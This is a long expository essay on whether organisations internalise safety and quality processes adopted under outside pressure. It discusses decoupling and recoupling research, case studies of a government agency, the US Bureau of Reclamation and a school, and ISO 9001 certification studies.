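# Whether safety processes adopted under outside pressure become internalised in organisations

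## What it means for an organisation to internalise a safety process

Organisations adopt many of their safety processes because someone outside requires them. For example, a law may require a risk assessment, a customer may ask for a certificate, or an insurer may want to see a written procedure. An organisation has internalised such a process when its members use it in their daily work and treat it as worth doing, regardless of any outside demand. Since the 1970s, sociologists and management scholars have studied why many organisations never internalise these processes, and what happens inside them instead.

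The law may require a supervisor at a chemical plant to sign a permit before a maintenance crew opens a pipe. The permit has boxes for whether the crew has drained the pipe, closed the valves on either side and tested the air. At one plant, the supervisor walks to the pipe, checks each item and sometimes sends the crew away, while at another, the supervisor signs the whole week's permits on Monday morning. An inspector who looks only at the files would find the same signed permits at both plants.

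### Why organisations adopt processes they do not use

The standard explanation of the Monday-morning permits comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They wanted to know why formal structure, such as departments, rules and procedures, spreads even where it does not control the work. Most theorists of the time assumed that organisations have this structure because it coordinates work efficiently, but field researchers kept finding that people broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspection was too vague to coordinate anything.

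Meyer and Rowan argue that ideas about what a proper organisation should have come from outside it, from laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' notions of negligence. They call these ideas myths because people take them for granted as the rational way to reach some goal, whatever their actual results. An organisation with the expected parts gains legitimacy, and with it funding, staff and protection from blame, while one without them looks negligent. For example, a building needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, or even closure by the state, regardless of whether anyone enforces them. They mention safety departments and safety programmes in the same passage. Later writers use "symbolic structures" for offices, policies or documents that signal compliance whatever their effect, and "institutional pressure" for the demand behind them.

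The structure that outsiders expect can conflict with an organisation's work. General rules fit particular cases badly, so a mandated curriculum may not suit the pupils in a given class, and a safety inspection may delay an urgent exchange with another firm. Money spent on winning approval adds to costs without helping production. Different outsiders also want incompatible things. An organisation can refuse the demand, but then it loses support. If it conforms rigidly, its dealings with others suffer. Admitting that the structure does not fit sacrifices the legitimacy it sought, and promising reform concedes that the present arrangement is inadequate.

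Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually choose an easier option, which they called decoupling: a lasting gap between formal policy and what people do. Managers delegate to professionals and do not monitor them closely. Goals stay vague, nobody collects data on results, and colleagues sort out practical problems among themselves. The gap stays hidden because everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. Inspection would undermine that assumption, so managers inspect rarely or only as a ritual. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments often help to maintain the gap by taking credentials at face value. In some fields, courts have come to accept a company's own compliance structures as evidence that it complies, a process known as legal endogeneity.

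Decoupling is not necessarily fraud. People who believe in the organisation work hard behind the scenes to get things right, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse than tightly run ones.

The sharpest criticism came from Tolbert and Zucker (1994), who belong to the same school. In *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, they argued that Meyer and Rowan contradict themselves by treating an institutionalised structure both as something people take for granted as necessary and effective and as something they routinely ignore. If everybody knows that a safety office changes nothing, it is hard to see why the office would still be valuable as a signal. Tolbert and Zucker also doubted that empty structures take as few resources as the theory implies, and noted that nobody had yet established how regularly organisations decouple structure from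 practice.

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews four decades of evidence that organisations decouple their formal policies from their daily practice. In one case, managers at Swedish Rail expected a radical reform to end in near chaos, but the trains and the operational supervisors carried on almost undisturbed because the reform had barely touched them. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals. It concludes that firms under identical pressure decouple in different ways and for different reasons, and that some of the gaps emerge without anyone planning them.

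Decoupling can also be unstable. In ceremonial adoption, an organisation takes on a process for the approval it brings, without using it in the work. But somebody has to staff the new office, and few people are content with a job that is only for show. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe law schools whose members at first thought it acceptable to keep published rankings separate from their work, but later policed themselves by them. When the gap between a process and the work closes in this way, it is called recoupling, which András Tilcsik also observed in a government agency. The gap can also widen. In another case from Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review, a firm's compliance programme had so little to do with its sales practices that unsound selling spread until outsiders noticed.

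### Where the pressure comes from

Organisations in the same line of business tend to end up with the same offices and policies. In *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (2000, first published 1983) attribute this resemblance to three processes. The first is coercion by those with power over the organisation, such as a state that attaches accounting rules to its grants or a customer who buys only from certified suppliers. The second is imitation, in which managers who do not know what works copy a competitor who seems to be doing well. The third is the spread of professional norms, as engineers or accountants who trained in similar schools bring similar ideas of proper practice to every employer.

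Organisations often resemble each other most in their formal structures. A study of American schools cited by Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that schools were more alike at the higher levels of administration than at the levels closer to teaching.

The research in the review only partly supports the idea that coercion produces empty compliance and professional norms produce real adoption. Organisations decouple policy from practice more under strong coercive pressure, and more again when they distrust whoever applies it. But companies with close government ties hesitate to decouple when those ties mean that officials may be watching, and in a survey of 302 senior financial executives, strong pressure from customers, suppliers and shareholders was associated with the use of ethics codes in strategic decisions. The outcome seems to depend on whether the party applying the pressure can see the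 work and has the trust of the people doing it. Some parties do not want to see the work. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show.

### Doing it, valuing it, and whether it works

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two ways a process can fail. In policy-practice decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan described, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, people carry out the process, but it does not serve its goal. For example, a supervisor may check every box on a permit form that omits the hazard most likely to kill the crew. Bromley and Powell consider means-ends decoupling the more prevalent of the two today, because pressure for accountability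 and transparency pushes organisations to do what their policies say even where nobody knows whether the policies work. They argue that this leads to growing internal complexity and perpetual reform, and draws resources away from the core task.

Ramoglou and colleagues studied a case of this at an international development charity. Its British head office introduced a count of beneficiaries to satisfy donors. Staff in Asia took the count seriously and shifted from small, locally designed projects to ones they could replicate and count, such as building toilets. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that anyone's health improved. The director for Asia told the researchers that the result was a success story "in the books" but a failure "for us".

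So a process can be thoroughly internalised and still useless. Strict compliance may even be the cause. Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review describes one argument that, where cause and effect are hard to observe, rigid rules remove the flexibility people need to reach the goal.

A separate distinction is between implementation, meaning what employees do, and internalisation, meaning whether they see value in the practice and feel committed to it. *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations* (Kostova and Roth, 2002) measured the two separately, using answers from 534 managers and 3,238 other employees in 104 subsidiary locations. *Towards explaining subsidiary implementation, integration, and internalization of MNC headquarters HRM practices* (Ahlvik and Björkman) confirmed in 105 subsidiaries of Nordic corporations that they are distinct. Combining the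 two gives four situations, shown here for the permit.

| | People see value in the permit | People see no value in it |
|---|---|---|
| **People carry out the checks** | Internalisation | Compliance that depends on the demand |
| **People do not carry out the checks** | Unintentional decoupling | Ceremonial adoption |

In the lower left cell, people believe in a process but don't use it. *Variations in Practice Adoption* (Gondo and Amis, 2013) argues that this may happen because, when everyone already agrees that a practice is good, nobody asks which old habits have to change for it to work. Its example is a study of sixteen hospitals that introduced a new technique for heart surgery. The less successful teams had not rejected the technique, but they failed to notice that it required surgeons and staff to communicate differently, and they went on speaking or keeping silent according to the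 old hierarchy.

### Safety culture

Internalisation concerns one process at a time. Safety culture is a wider term for the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals. A plant may have internalised its permit system and still have a poor safety culture if managers override engineers on everything the permits do not cover. The term comes from the inquiries into the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert body that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the accident that year. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues overriding priority and the attention they deserve.

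Internalisation is difficult to measure because core values, the part that matters most, are the hardest to observe. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, distinguish these values from behaviour, which an observer can see, and from attitudes, which a researcher can infer or ask about. Uncovering core values probably takes long observation on site. Culture, which Strauch (2015) describes as deep-seated, also changes slowly. A survey a few months after a new programme may therefore show little more than that staff have learned the programme's vocabulary.

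Most assessments of safety culture use questionnaires. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) compared questionnaires with interviews from a 2010 assessment of the Norwegian railways, found that the results differed, and concluded that questionnaires were insufficient on their own. The rail administration put considerable effort into remedies, but a follow-up in 2011 suggested that they suffered from much the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to correct.

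In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared a 2003 survey of safety culture on Snorre Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, with two investigations of a very serious incident there in 2004. The survey results were far more favourable than the investigators' findings. Hindsight may explain part of the difference, since investigators who know that something went badly wrong will look for faults and find them. Even so, a good survey score did not guarantee that the platform was safe.

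### Four tests

Conduct is better evidence of internalisation than attitudes, which are hard to observe. Four tests recur in various forms in research on imposed processes: whether people use the process in daily work, keep it up when nobody inspects, keep it when it is burdensome, and keep it after the outside pressure weakens or ends.

To count as being in daily use, the permit must sometimes change how work on the pipe is done. Good evidence would be refused permits, corrected entries, and signing times that match the times of the jobs. If no permit is refused in a year, it is more likely that nobody is checking than that every job was perfectly prepared.

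An organisation passes the inspection test if its practice looks much the same on the night shift as on the day of the audit. Assessors can establish this through unannounced visits or records that the work itself produces, such as valve logs, but not through interviews arranged a month ahead.

Organisations differ more clearly in whether they follow a safety process when doing so is expensive. Suppose a shipment is late and the air test at the pipe fails. It is evidence of internalisation if the plant's managers accept the delay and the supervisor who caused it does not suffer for it. But a firm may accept the delay merely because the fine for skipping the test would be larger, so the better evidence comes from cases where safety costs more than any penalty the firm could expect.

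The last test is whether the checks continue after the outside pressure ends, preferably for long enough that people who never knew the old rule are carrying them out. Researchers can rarely arrange the event this test needs, such as the repeal of a law, the departure of a customer or a regulator losing its staff. There is some reason for pessimism. In *Resistance to Multilateral Influence on Reform* (2012), a World Bank paper on private investment in infrastructure, Henisz and Zelner argue that reforms imposed by a powerful outsider without legitimate authority are more open to later change than reforms that arise without such coercion. Their finding concerns governments and one kind of coercion, and a safety law from an elected legislature may have a more lasting effect.

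A structure can outlast the law that required it through inertia because, as Tolbert and Zucker point out, keeping a structure is easier than building a new one. It therefore passes the survival test only if people still use it. A process that passes all four tests may still be the wrong one, as with the toilets.

### Belief or routine

Scholars disagree about whether people must believe in a process for it to count as internalised. One view is that they must. Kamarova and Gagne (2024) hold that internalising the value of a change is at the core of both adopting and maintaining it. They draw on self-determination theory, which describes motivation as ranging from having no motive, through degrees of accepting an activity's value, to doing it for its own sake. People internalise a value more readily when the work meets their needs for competence, autonomy and good relations with others. If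 this is right, an employer who imposes a process with threats and no explanation makes people less likely to accept its value, and so less likely to keep following it.

The other view is that a process is internalised once it becomes a stable routine. Tolbert and Zucker describe three stages. In habitualisation, an organisation develops a set response to a recurring problem and writes it into its procedures. In objectification, the practice spreads as decision-makers come to agree on its worth, often with help from consultants or professionals who promote it. In sedimentation, it passes to newcomers who never knew its origin and take it for granted. Zucker had tested part of this in a 1977 experiment, which found that the more a way of acting seemed to exist independently of the particular people involved, the more readily participants passed it on, kept to it over time and resisted attempts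 to change it. On this account, a supervisor who tests the air because that is how the job is done has internalised the permit more firmly than one who could argue for it.

Both views have evidence behind them, and they bear on different tests. Routine should be enough for daily use and for the night shift, which test what people do without thinking. When a check becomes expensive, or the law behind it disappears, somebody has to decide whether to keep it, and a check that nobody can defend is at risk of being dropped. Belief without routine is not enough either, as the sixteen hospitals showed. Internalisation, as defined here, therefore requires both use and a sense that the process is worth doing. People can show that sense through their conduct, for instance by objecting when someone proposes to skip the check, and need not be privately enthusiastic.

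### Three flaws in the evidence

The most common weakness in studies of imposed processes is that willing adopters differ from other organisations. If certified plants have fewer accidents than uncertified ones, the certificate may have helped, or managers who already cared about safety may have been more likely to seek it. The timing of adoption matters for similar reasons. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that firms which adopted long-term pay plans for chief executives late, under institutional pressure, were less likely to implement them than firms which had adopted them early. A study of early adopters would therefore overstate how often organisations implement a process once everyone must adopt it. Researchers dispute how far motives explain this pattern, since later research found that early and late adopters alike sought both efficiency and legitimacy. The better designs follow the same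 organisations before and after the demand, or compare organisations just inside a law's reach with those just outside it.

The person who answers a questionnaire about a safety programme is also often the person who runs it, and the errors are unlikely to be random. Another study in the same review found that the firms that most fervently proclaimed their conformity were the ones that had not made the changes. Kostova and Roth reduced the problem by asking ordinary employees as well as managers. Direct observation reduces it further but is much more expensive, so it is less common.

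Studies can also miss organisations that have dropped the process. A firm that gives up its certificate is no longer on the register, and one that has closed its safety office has nobody to answer the survey. New offices are often short-lived, and according to Tolbert and Zucker, some last only as long as their first holder stays in the job. A researcher who samples the offices that exist in a given year will therefore find mostly durable ones and conclude that such offices last. But this bias may not always make internalisation look more common than it is. If Meyer and Rowan were right that conforming for show helps an organisation survive, the survivors will include many that are good at doing so. To find out how the missing organisations distort the results, a researcher has to follow every organisation that adopted the process in a certain year, including those that later dropped it.

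## A government agency whose paper rules became its practice

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) reconstructs how a gap between policy and practice opened, persisted and then closed at a government agency in a post-Communist country. A study of an organisation at a single point in time cannot show whether such a gap will last. The agency distributed public money among its subsidiaries. Tilcsik interviewed officers involved in the allocation and read the agency's internal documents, so he could compare what people remembered with what the agency had written at the time.

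### From paper to practice

The agency's officers had been settling budgets case by case, using their own judgement and negotiating with the subsidiaries. Outsiders then demanded that the agency allocate money by explicit rules. This conflicted with the officers' beliefs about how to run the agency, but openly refusing would have damaged its legitimacy, so they adopted the rules on paper and went on dividing the money as before.

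Even rules adopted for show required people to work through the figures and produce documents that outsiders would find credible, so the agency hired staff with suitable training. These recruits took the rules seriously and thought the agency ought to follow them. At first they had little say over where the money went. Over the years their number grew and some rose to senior posts, while officers who preferred the old way lost influence. Eventually the agency was allocating money by the rules.

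Tilcsik did not argue that decoupling always ends like this. In his account, the officers in power decoupled the policy because it conflicted with their beliefs. To keep up the appearance of compliance, the agency had to hire people with different training rather than just give existing staff a few extra forms. The recruits believed in the policy and gained the numbers and rank to act on it. If they had not believed in it, or had not been promoted, the calculations could have gone unused indefinitely.

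The case fits poorly with Meyer and Rowan's theory, in which decoupling, the gap between formal rules and actual practice, lasts because people assume good faith and avoid inspecting each other. No outsider had to expose the gap at the agency. The officers who wanted to protect the old practice undermined it themselves, because staffing the paper system changed who worked there.

One case shows that this can happen, but not how often. We cannot use it to separate the effect of the recruits from other changes in post-Communist governments over the same years, including the retirement of officials trained under the old regime. An agency that had hired nobody for show might have moved to explicit rules too, only later. A closing gap between rules and practice is also unusually easy to see in budgets, because a researcher can compare the sum the rules prescribe with the sum a subsidiary received.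 Safety checks rarely leave such a clear record. The agency came to use the rules in its daily work, but we cannot tell from this alone whether its officers would have kept them if the outside demand had ended.

### Environmental review at the Bureau of Reclamation

A similar change took place in the 1970s at the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds and runs dams in the American West. For *Legally Mediated Identity*, Espeland (1994) drew on fieldwork, interviews, archives and a year she spent working as a social analyst on one of the Bureau's studies.

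The outside demand was the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970. Before any action that might significantly affect the environment, a federal agency has to write an environmental impact statement. The agency must compare several alternatives, including doing nothing, then publish the statement and respond to comments. The Act's sponsors lacked the power to change each agency's mission, so they tried to change decisions through the information that went into them. The Act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful alternative, so an agency could easily comply only on paper.

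The Bureau at first treated the Act as a minor legal problem to fix. "How were we supposed to know that this law would matter?" one experienced manager asked Espeland. For decades the Bureau had been planning Orme Dam in central Arizona, which would have flooded most of the small reservation where the Yavapai lived. In the first 30 years of planning, none of its reports on the dam acknowledged that the Yavapai had anything to do with the decision. The first impact statement, written in 1972 for the larger water project that included the dam, did not mention them.

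It came to matter because environmental groups learned to use the statements against projects they opposed, and because the courts forced agencies to hire new kinds of employees to prepare them. The Bureau's managers accepted this only gradually. In 1976 the Bureau published its first statement devoted to Orme Dam, and had outside consultants analyse the consequences for the Yavapai. The consultants reasoned that the tribe had survived forced relocations before, so it would probably survive another. The statement, which the Bureau later withdrew, helped mobilise opposition to the dam.

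In 1978 the Bureau began a new study, the largest and most expensive in its history. Planners, sociologists, biologists and decision-making specialists designed and managed it. The Bureau had been forced to hire such people after the Act, and they stood out in an organisation that engineers had dominated since 1902. *The Struggle for Water* (Espeland, 1998) calls them the New Guard, and calls the older engineers committed to the dam the Old Guard. The New Guard had the difficult task of applying a law that most of the agency disliked while establishing some authority of their own.

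The Bureau's new staff appealed to science. They built a formal procedure for including information that the Bureau had often left out, such as information that was hard to quantify or that counted against a dam. They scored each alternative on its economic costs and benefits, its social effects and the public's preferences. The Bureau could use the procedure to show a court that it had considered the alternatives carefully, and the procedure gave people who were not engineers a recognised expertise.

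In 1981 the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, decided against Orme Dam. The government chose instead to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere. Espeland argues that without the legal duty to prepare alternatives, nobody would have devised this compromise and the Bureau would surely have built Orme Dam. But the Yavapai had also campaigned against the dam outside the study. That September nearly 100 of them, about a quarter of the community, had walked 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol, and the news coverage was sympathetic. It is hard to say how much the new procedure contributed to the decision and how much the campaign did.

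The procedure served its purpose imperfectly even when the Bureau carried it out in earnest. It put every effect on a common scale, so the forced relocation of the Yavapai became a weighted number alongside flood control and the relocation of other residents. The Yavapai considered their land beyond price and thought trading it off against anything else was absurd. They also objected that the study had no way to account for the government's earlier promise that they could stay there for ever. This resembles means-ends decoupling, although the process at least brought a community that the Bureau had previously ignored into the decision.

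Officers at Tilcsik's funding agency hired new staff to keep up appearances, and the recruits gained power from within. At the Bureau, judges compelled the hiring, and opponents of a badly prepared statement could go back to court, so the new staff had allies outside the organisation from the beginning. Their success is therefore weaker evidence than Tilcsik's case that a process can take hold through hiring alone.

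Later events suggest that environmental review never spread far beyond what the law demanded. *Environmental review of western water project operations* (Benson, 2011) found that the Bureau, which operates hundreds of dams in seventeen states, had largely been excused from reviewing how it stores and releases water at them, even though this often causes serious environmental harm. Benson urged the Bureau to review its long-term operations whether or not the law required it to, which would have been less necessary if the agency had fully internalised the practice. The Bureau's retreat from building dams is not clear evidence that its values changed either. High Country News (1995) described a Bureau chief convinced he could supply more water without new dams, but added that inflation, diminishing returns and environmentalism had made them nearly impossible to build anyway.

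The outside demand has recently weakened. The Interior Department, to which the Bureau belongs, revised its rules for environmental review in 2025 and finalised them in February 2026. Circle of Blue's *Federal Water Tap, March 2, 2026* (2026) reported that the rules limit most impact statements to 150 pages and generally to two years, and no longer require agencies to invite public comment on drafts. The Bureau of Reclamation's *BOR 2026 NEPA Guidance Document* (2026) instructs staff to apply the streamlined procedures broadly. An agency can hardly refuse an order from its own department, so the guidance is weak evidence of what its biologists and planners think. Better evidence will come from what they do where they still have a choice, such as whether they keep inviting comments on drafts.

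### A principal who enforced the rules

A new leader can close the gap between official rules and practice much faster than hiring and promotion, which take years. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes what happened when a new principal did this at an urban elementary school in the United States, based on two years of observation. The school officially accepted accountability, the idea that teachers should answer to common standards and measured results, but earlier administrators had largely let teachers run their classrooms as they thought best. The new principal began to watch what teachers did and hold them to the official rules.

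The teachers called the result "turmoil". Under the old arrangement they had known what others expected of them and what counted as good work, and they lost that certainty when the principal intervened. Many came to see the earlier period as orderly, and they organised against her. The school had always officially accepted the rules she enforced, but to the teachers, enforcing them changed the terms of the job.

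By the definition used here, the school had recoupled its policy and practice without internalising the policy. Teachers changed what they did because someone with authority was watching, and many did not think the change was worth making. The change at Tilcsik's agency was more settled because the people applying the rules already believed in them. The two cases cannot show that gradual change is always better, and a hospital that discovers a dangerous gap in its procedures cannot wait for sympathetic staff to be promoted.

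Leaders can also use their position to keep practice separate from policy. In *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, Duncan and Everitt (2022) studied how school principals carried out state-required teacher evaluations. They found that, to spare teachers stress, principals often let them stage a "dog and pony show" for the formal evaluation, and sometimes helped. Teachers followed the district's policy in that lesson but not in their everyday lessons. An evaluator who saw only the staged lesson would have concluded that the policy was in use.

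### When the person in charge expects only ceremony

At the toilet-building charity that Ramoglou and colleagues studied, the UK director told the researchers that he had introduced a count of beneficiaries only to give supporters some sense of the scale of the charity's work. He knew that the count could not capture what the projects achieved, and was frustrated that some people had come to regard it as the most important thing. Several managers in Asia could hardly believe that head office expected them to take such a poor measure seriously.

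Ramoglou and colleagues call this an institutional accident. A ritual meant for outsiders became real practice because nobody had told the staff it was a ritual. Ramoglou and colleagues first assumed that pressure from donors had forced the charity to change, and a researcher who read only the reports would probably have concluded the same.

Ramoglou and colleagues develop a general argument from this case about people who promote rules, whether in government or at a head office. A person who insists that an organisation must do well on a measure may believe in it and want people to use it, doubt it but want them to use it anyway, or not care what happens. The person may also think the measure harmful and expect everyone to understand that they should adopt it for show. Ramoglou and colleagues believe that this last attitude is common, because people who promote official policies risk their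 professional standing if they criticise them openly, but do not want the organisations in their care to suffer from following those policies.

Unspoken expectations like these work only among people who share a background. A manager who has watched colleagues praise a metric in meetings and then throw the figures away knows how to interpret the next announcement, but staff in an office on another continent may not. Ramoglou and colleagues recommend that policymakers who cannot rely on this shared understanding say plainly which practices are for outsiders and why staff should not organise their work around them. This would be hard to do publicly, because the metric would lose much of its value as a signal once donors learned that the charity did not take it seriously.

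The argument has more theory than evidence behind it. The director explained his intentions after the metric had caused harm, when he had good reason to say that he never meant it to guide the work. Ramoglou and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone cannot settle how often policymakers think this way. They also limit their case for ceremony to accounting and auditing practices that turn an organisation's work into numbers, and hold that organisations should commit to ethical practices in earnest. Safety processes include both kinds of practice. Testing the air before a crew opens a pipe protects lives, but a monthly target for completed permits is a number that can displace the work it measures.

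### When hiring, turnover and enforcement fail

Staff hired for show are unlikely to change anything if they have no authority. The recruits in Tilcsik's agency rose to posts where they could influence the allocation, and the Bureau's new staff managed a study that its leaders needed to make a decision that would hold up in court. If either group had only written reports that no one had to read, its members' belief in the process might not have affected the work. Privacy officers, who entered companies under similar legal pressure, also need access to the decisions they are meant to influence.

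An organisation can also obtain the documents without employing the people who write them. The Bureau did this in 1976, when it paid consultants to assess how the dam would affect the Yavapai. Consultants leave after delivering their report, so they do not attend later meetings, compete for promotion or train their successors. The process that changed Tilcsik's agency therefore cannot begin.

The organisation may also change its recruits more than they change it. Ramoglou and colleagues point out that newcomers learn the real rules by watching senior colleagues say one thing and do another, and grow surer of those rules when this has no consequences. A single safety specialist who joins a department of sceptics may learn within a year to leave the files alone. People who arrive in a group, with shared training and colleagues elsewhere whose respect they value, are probably harder to change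 in this way. Managers who understand this and want to keep the gap between the rules and practice can choose recruits who won't object to it.

Turnover helps turn paper rules into practice only if the people who join differ from those who leave. In the post-Communist agency they did, because the paper rules required skills that the existing officers lacked. Where senior staff pick successors who share their views, a generation can retire without any change in practice. Turnover can also reverse progress, because the people who put the rules into practice eventually retire too, and a hiring freeze or new priorities may mean that nobody with their training replaces them.

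Enforcement by a leader is quicker but depends heavily on that person's judgement and on how long they stay. A leader who enforces a bad rule spreads the damage, as the charity did by accident when its staff mistook the count of beneficiaries for an order. Even if the rule is good, teachers who comply while the principal is watching may not do so under a successor who stays out of their classrooms. Part of the practice may last if they have come to see some use in the rules by then, but they will probably drop the rules as soon as they can if they still remember them mainly as the cause of the turmoil.

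## Quality management standards in firms and hospitals

Researchers can compare thousands of organisations that adopted ISO 9001, an international quality management standard, many of them because a customer demanded it. By the end of 2001, more than 560,000 sites in 159 countries had adopted it or another standard in its family, according to *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005).

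### What the standard requires

ISO 9001 covers how an organisation works rather than what it makes, so it does not state how much weight a ladder must bear. It requires a ladder manufacturer to find out what its customers and the law require of the ladder, decide how staff will make it, check the product before it leaves and keep records of the results. If a rung snaps in testing, the firm must deal with the faulty ladders, find the cause and change its process to stop the fault recurring. The firm must also audit itself, and its senior managers must regularly review the results.

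The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, first published ISO 9001 in 1987. The standard belongs to the ISO 9000 family, and researchers used to call ISO 9001 certification "ISO 9000 certification". The 1994 edition heavily emphasised documents because it was meant to help suppliers demonstrate their capability to outsiders, as Beck and Walgenbach explain in *The economic consequences of ISO 9000 Certification*. The 2000 and 2015 editions shifted the emphasis from written procedures towards results, improvement and risk.

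The standard is based on the idea that clear, documented procedures make output more consistent. If the ladder maker measures quality all the time, it should catch defects earlier, when they cost less to fix. Writing a procedure down can also show that a step is no longer needed, and new employees can learn the job without relying on one experienced colleague's memory.

A firm seeking a certificate hires a certification body, usually a private company overseen by a national accreditation body, because the organisation that publishes the standard does not issue certificates. The auditors review the firm's documents, then visit to interview staff, watch the work and compare a sample of records with the procedures. The firm must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditors return about once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers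 only part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal. Other management standards use the same arrangement, including ISO 14001 for the environment and ISO 42001 for AI.

These audits are a weak check on whether people use the system between visits. The firm pays the auditor and usually knows the date of the visit, so a manager can fill in missing records in the two weeks beforehand. Research on American audits of the environmental standard, cited by Corbett and colleagues, also found noticeable differences in how auditors interpreted it. Corbett and colleagues thought some of the causes, such as uneven training and experience, probably affected ISO 9000 audits too.

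### Why customers ask for a certificate

In a German survey that Beck and Walgenbach cite, 70% of respondents answered "yes" or "partly yes" when asked whether customers expected certification. The German business press warned that firms without a certificate would lose market share, and the European Commission referred to the standards in several technical directives. In 1996, 266 of the 931 mechanical engineering firms in Beck and Walgenbach's sample held a certificate and another 373 were applying for one. American firms also faced this demand through trade, and those that exported more to Europe were more likely to seek certification.

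A buyer who asks suppliers for a quality certificate can avoid inspecting each one. A retailer that sells a factory's ladders will notice if they break, but will probably never see whether the factory investigates the cause. This makes it easy for the factory to hold the certificate without following the certified procedures in its daily work, which is known as decoupling.

Researchers distinguish between external motives for seeking certification, such as meeting a customer's demand or improving public image, and internal motives, such as reducing defects or simplifying production. A firm can have both. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that firms with mainly external motives will use the standard least.

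### Whether the original motive matters

Most research on the standard cannot test this prediction, because it records only whether a firm has a certificate. Tarí, Molina-Azorín and colleagues (2020), in *Internalization of Quality Management Standards*, searched 890 articles and found only 26 that examined differences in how certified firms apply the standard. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure internalisation, so Tarí and colleagues propose ten questions, some about daily practice and others about continuous improvement. The questions are more about use than belief, so a high score may not mean that staff think the process is worth doing.

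For *An integrated framework for ISO 9000 motivation, depth of ISO implementation*, Jang and Lin (2008) sent a questionnaire to 1,668 certified companies in Taiwan and received 441 usable answers. They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates several linked relationships at once. External motives were associated with deeper implementation only through internal motives. For example, a retailer's demand for a certificate might lead a ladder maker to look at how many ladders customers return, and its managers might then decide that they want fewer returns, which gives them their own reason to use the procedures. Without that internal motive, the retailer's demand would not predict deeper implementation.

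This result suggests that outside pressure can start internalisation if managers also find their own reason for adopting the standard. But the companies were surveyed only once, so the data cannot establish the order of events that the model assumes. Managers who found the standard useful may also have come to believe that they had wanted it from the start. About three-quarters of the companies did not return a usable response, and those where the system had become a formality may have been less likely to reply.

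In a survey of 281 certified organisations in Australia, external motives played a more direct role. Both internal and external motives were associated with greater internalisation, which was associated with better operations and, through them, better business results. When strong and weak performers were analysed separately, external motives were associated with greater internalisation only among the weak performers. Strong firms may already have been doing much of what their customers demanded, leaving weak firms with more to learn from those demands, but the survey did not test this explanation.

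Boiral and Roy (2007), in *ISO 9000*, studied 872 certified Canadian firms and found that both the kind and the strength of a firm's motives played a key role in whether implementation succeeded and whether certification caused problems. They distinguished four types of adopter: quality enthusiasts, ISO integrators, ritual integrators and dissidents. The ritual integrators come closest to ceremonial adoption. As Tarí and colleagues read the study, bureaucratic problems may arise when internal and external reasons are both weak. A firm that only wants to please its customers may therefore do better than one with no strong reason.

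The most important contrary evidence comes from *Internalization of ISO 9001* (Allur, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Casadesús, 2014), which surveyed 110 early adopters of the standard in Spain in 1999 and again in 2011. Organisations that adopted it for internal reasons had internalised it no more than the others and gained no more from it. Organisations that used it more in daily work did report greater long-term benefits.

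The two surveys, 12 years apart, allow a comparison of what organisations first reported with how they later worked. Organisations gave their motives in 1999, so they could not have adjusted their answers to fit the 2011 results. In that time managers could leave and customers could change their demands, so the second survey is better evidence of lasting practice than a questionnaire sent a year after certification would be.

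The survey still relies on organisations' own accounts of how they used the standard and how they benefited, and a respondent who believes in the system is likely to rate both highly. It also leaves out organisations that had closed by 2011. With only 110 organisations, it might have missed a modest effect of motive. All were early adopters, so the result may not hold for firms that sought a certificate later, when most of their competitors already had one.

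Even with these limits, the Spanish survey is better suited to the question than surveys that ask about motives and use at the same time. It suggests that a firm's reasons for seeking certification are a poor predictor of its practice a decade later. Allur and colleagues describe adoption as a process that changes over time, in which the certification bodies play an important role. If they are right, a firm can come to use a standard it first adopted to satisfy customers, or let the standard lapse despite initial enthusiasm.

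### Eight small firms in Spain

*Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* draws on 65 interviews in eight Spanish firms that had adopted the standard over a long period. The researchers interviewed general managers, middle managers and ordinary employees, so they did not have to rely on the person responsible for the quality system. They found a gap between what firms said about the standard and what they did with it. The firms tended to adopt it symbolically because of internal circumstances rather than to adapt to outside pressure.

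The study compares certification to a university degree, since graduates with the same degree can know very different amounts. Firms with the same certificate can also work very differently, because the standard lets each firm decide how to meet most of the requirements.

Another interview study in Tarí and colleagues' review found that internalisation depended on, among other things, the involvement of middle managers, the form of the documents, employees' qualifications and whether employees took an active part in audits. Suppose two ladder makers face the same demand from a retailer they both supply. At one, the production manager writes the procedures with the people who cut and weld the rungs. The other buys a manual from a consultant. Only the first firm's staff are likely to recognise the procedures as a description of their work.

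Outside pressure may still be important despite these findings. If all eight firms wanted a certificate for similar outside reasons, those reasons could not explain the differences between the firms, even if they strongly influenced the decision to seek one. Employees also see the internal causes every day, while a customer may have demanded the certificate before they joined. Outside pressure probably explains the decision to adopt the standard better than it explains why some firms use it.

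### Evidence from accounts, payrolls and injury records

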